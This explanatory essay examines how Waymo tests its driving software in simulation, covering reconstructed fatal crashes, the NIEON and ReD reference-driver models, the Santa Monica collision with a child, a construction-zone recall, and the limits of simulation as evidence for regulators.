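Waymo has also tested its software on reconstructions of real crashes, which avoid the objection that people would never drive that way. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, of which 72 met the study's criteria. An outside engineering firm used police reports, photographs and other evidence to work out how everyone had moved, without knowing that its client was Waymo.

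The team then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's driving system, the Waymo Driver. In some runs the Waymo Driver replaced the initiator, whose unexpected move led to the crash, and in others it replaced the responder, who had to react.

If the human driver was speeding and the Waymo Driver keeps to the limit in the replay, it reaches the crash site later and may miss the other vehicle by luck. To prevent this, the team shifted the Waymo Driver's starting point so that both parties would reach the crash site at the same moment if neither reacted. In the replay, the other party took no evasive action, even if the real person had.

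| Role of the Waymo Driver | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo Driver from behind. According to Waymo (2021), the software avoided the collision or reduced its severity in all 20 simulations with a pedestrian or cyclist.

The result for initiators mostly shows that the software would not have made the original driver's mistake, such as running a red light. The result for responders is more informative, but each case rests on a single reconstruction. Scanlon and colleagues warn that the study is not a comprehensive estimate of safety.

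Its severity measure also hides trade-offs. The team estimated each party's risk of serious injury, defined by the same medical grade as in the Munich planner, and used the highest value as the crash's severity. Publishing each party's risk, which the calculation already produces, would show whom the software had endangered.

Drivers in fatal crashes are also a weak benchmark, since some of them may have been drunk or distracted. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used a stricter one called NIEON, a model of a sober driver who always watches the road. In 16 of the reconstructed conflicts, the Waymo Driver prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The Waymo Driver removed 93% of the serious-injury risk and NIEON removed 84%, so NIEON left more than twice as much risk. The difference of two collisions could easily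 be due to chance, and all 16 conflicts come from one city.

### An attentive driver who can still crash

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver) and described it as a benchmark for a careful, competent human. The safety standards in British law and the UN's draft rules use nearly the same words. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also predicts what the person would do. Unlike the reference drivers in CARS, ReD can steer.

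*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains the underlying model, which Waymo developed with Delft University of Technology. The simulated driver estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from its apparent size and how quickly that size grows. It then generates many possible futures for that vehicle, with a bias towards those in which the other driver obeys the rules.

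The driver has a plan and a set of preferences, such as keeping its speed, staying in its lane and avoiding collisions. Surprise builds up while the plan seems likely to violate those preferences. When it reaches a threshold, the driver picks the best of a limited number of new plans.

In one example, two cars travel at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, and the car in front brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake, for a total reaction time of 1.4 seconds.

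The team adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in this situation and in one where an oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane. The team then tested the model, without further changes, on a situation where a car turns right into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's in a driving simulator.

The model also reproduces human failures. When the oncoming car entered the lane at a medium angle, most people in the simulator study crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. With ten times as many plans to compare, it crashed in 51.6%. A version without random variation in its predictions avoided every collision, so a driver who correctly guessed what the other car would do could have avoided the crash.

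This is sensible for a model of people, but it makes ReD a lenient standard where people usually crash. An automated car could hit the oncoming vehicle in half of these runs and still do much better than the reference. As with the reference drivers in CARS, a crash by ReD doesn't prove the collision was unavoidable.

The published tests also don't cover the street scene. Each of the three situations involves one other vehicle, which never reacts to the simulated driver. Schumann and colleagues write that the model needs more perceptual variables to handle a pedestrian moving into the road, and more work to handle road users hidden behind objects. The model measures the severity of a collision by relative speed alone, so it would treat hitting a pedestrian or a car at 20 km/h as equally bad. Outside researchers can study these limits because Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial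 licence.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the oncoming lane and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. It braked, but the area near its front-right headlight hit her. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

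Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Waymo doesn't name the model, but it was probably NIEON, since ReD came out five months later.

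The comparison is plausible. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², braking about a quarter of a second earlier accounts for the whole difference between 14 and 6 mph, and an automated car can easily react that much faster than a person.

However, Waymo compares the two drivers in "this same situation", which presumably includes the speed of 17 mph. For a car that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, the impact speed v follows from the initial speed v₀:

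v² = v₀² − 2ad.

Braking from 17 to 6 mph reduced the square of the car's speed by 17² − 6², or 253. The same braking over the same distance would stop a car from any speed up to √253, or about 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, the car would have stopped before reaching her if she had appeared at the same distance. A slower car would also have arrived later, so the outcome might have differed in other ways.

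The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating this earlier part of the event, including whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). A model that takes over only once the child appears cannot show whether it did. Waymo says ReD can also represent how a careful driver anticipates risks, so once the model has been extended to hidden pedestrians, the company could use it to estimate a suitable approach speed.

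The NTSB's report of 3 March does not determine a probable cause. The Straits Times' November article on another Waymo investigation, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation but gave no outcome.

The collision resembles the street scene, but it probably did not involve a trade-off. At 17 mph (27 km/h), a car on a dry road can stop in less distance than it needs to swerve, so steering would not have helped. The useful test is to generate many versions of the scene with different approach speeds and hiding places, and check whether the car slows down before anyone appears.

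### The construction-zone recall

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes, which may have acted separately or together: the software wrongly put avoiding other hazards on the freeway first, and it did not recognise that it was entering a construction zone.

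In six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo's cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. For these seven, Waymo gives both recognition failures and avoiding other hazards as possible causes, but it does not name the hazards or say how many cars were avoiding one.

The remedy is stronger evidence that ranking was part of the problem. In its original filing of 17 June, also published by NHTSA, Waymo promised only better performance around construction zones. In the amended filing of 2 July, it says the new software recognises the zones better, slows down when it may be in one, and gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards. Waymo would probably not have needed to change the priorities if poor recognition had been the only fault.

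This was therefore very probably a real failure to rank risks correctly, in cars carrying the public. It also affected who bore the risk, since a car that enters a closed lane to avoid a hazard in traffic may protect its passengers and other drivers while endangering road workers. The filing mentions no collisions or injuries, and staying out of the closed lane may have been safe for everyone, so the events do not show how the software handles a forced choice.

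A simulation could separate the two causes. The tester would run the same closure with no other hazard nearby, then add a hazard and increase it in small steps. A car that enters the closed lane in every version has probably failed to recognise the closure. If the car enters only once the hazard reaches a certain level, the planner is ranking the hazard above the risk of entering the closed lane, and that level is where its ranking changes.

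### What simulation can prove to a regulator

A failed run is the easiest result to use because it shows that the software can fail in the simulated situation, and the developer can repeat the run with changes to find the cause. If the car also fails with a dummy on a closed track, errors in the simulated images cannot explain the failure.

If the software passes n independent runs, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by the same algebra that gives the distance needed to observe a rare event. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate is probably below 0.1% on scenes like those the generator produces, but applying this bound to real traffic requires importance weights.

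Simulation is better suited to comparing two versions of the software on the same scenes, such as before and after a repair. Even a repair that does well in simulation may not work on the road. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass stopped school buses. It had already installed the new software by November. According to The Straits Times, most of the incidents happened after the new software was installed, and NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The company presumably tested the repair before releasing it, but the tests evidently missed some situations the cars would meet.

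A regulator can measure part of the gap between simulation and road by simulating events whose outcome is already known. In Santa Monica, the real car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo could recreate the scene in its World Model, run the software version that was on the car, and compare when the simulated and real cars braked and how fast they were going at contact. If the simulated car stopped in time, the generated scene would be too easy. One match could be luck, so the regulator should choose many events, including near misses, before Waymo runs any of them. Waymo must also keep the recreated scenes out of the data used to tune the simulator.

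Such a check would still cover only situations similar to those that have already happened. It cannot show how other people, such as the driver in the next lane, would have reacted if the car had done something else, and a trade-off test requires that information.

The public cannot yet do even the simpler check. NHTSA asked Waymo for all tests and simulations related to the Santa Monica collision, along with their measures and findings. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes this question but leaves out the answer.
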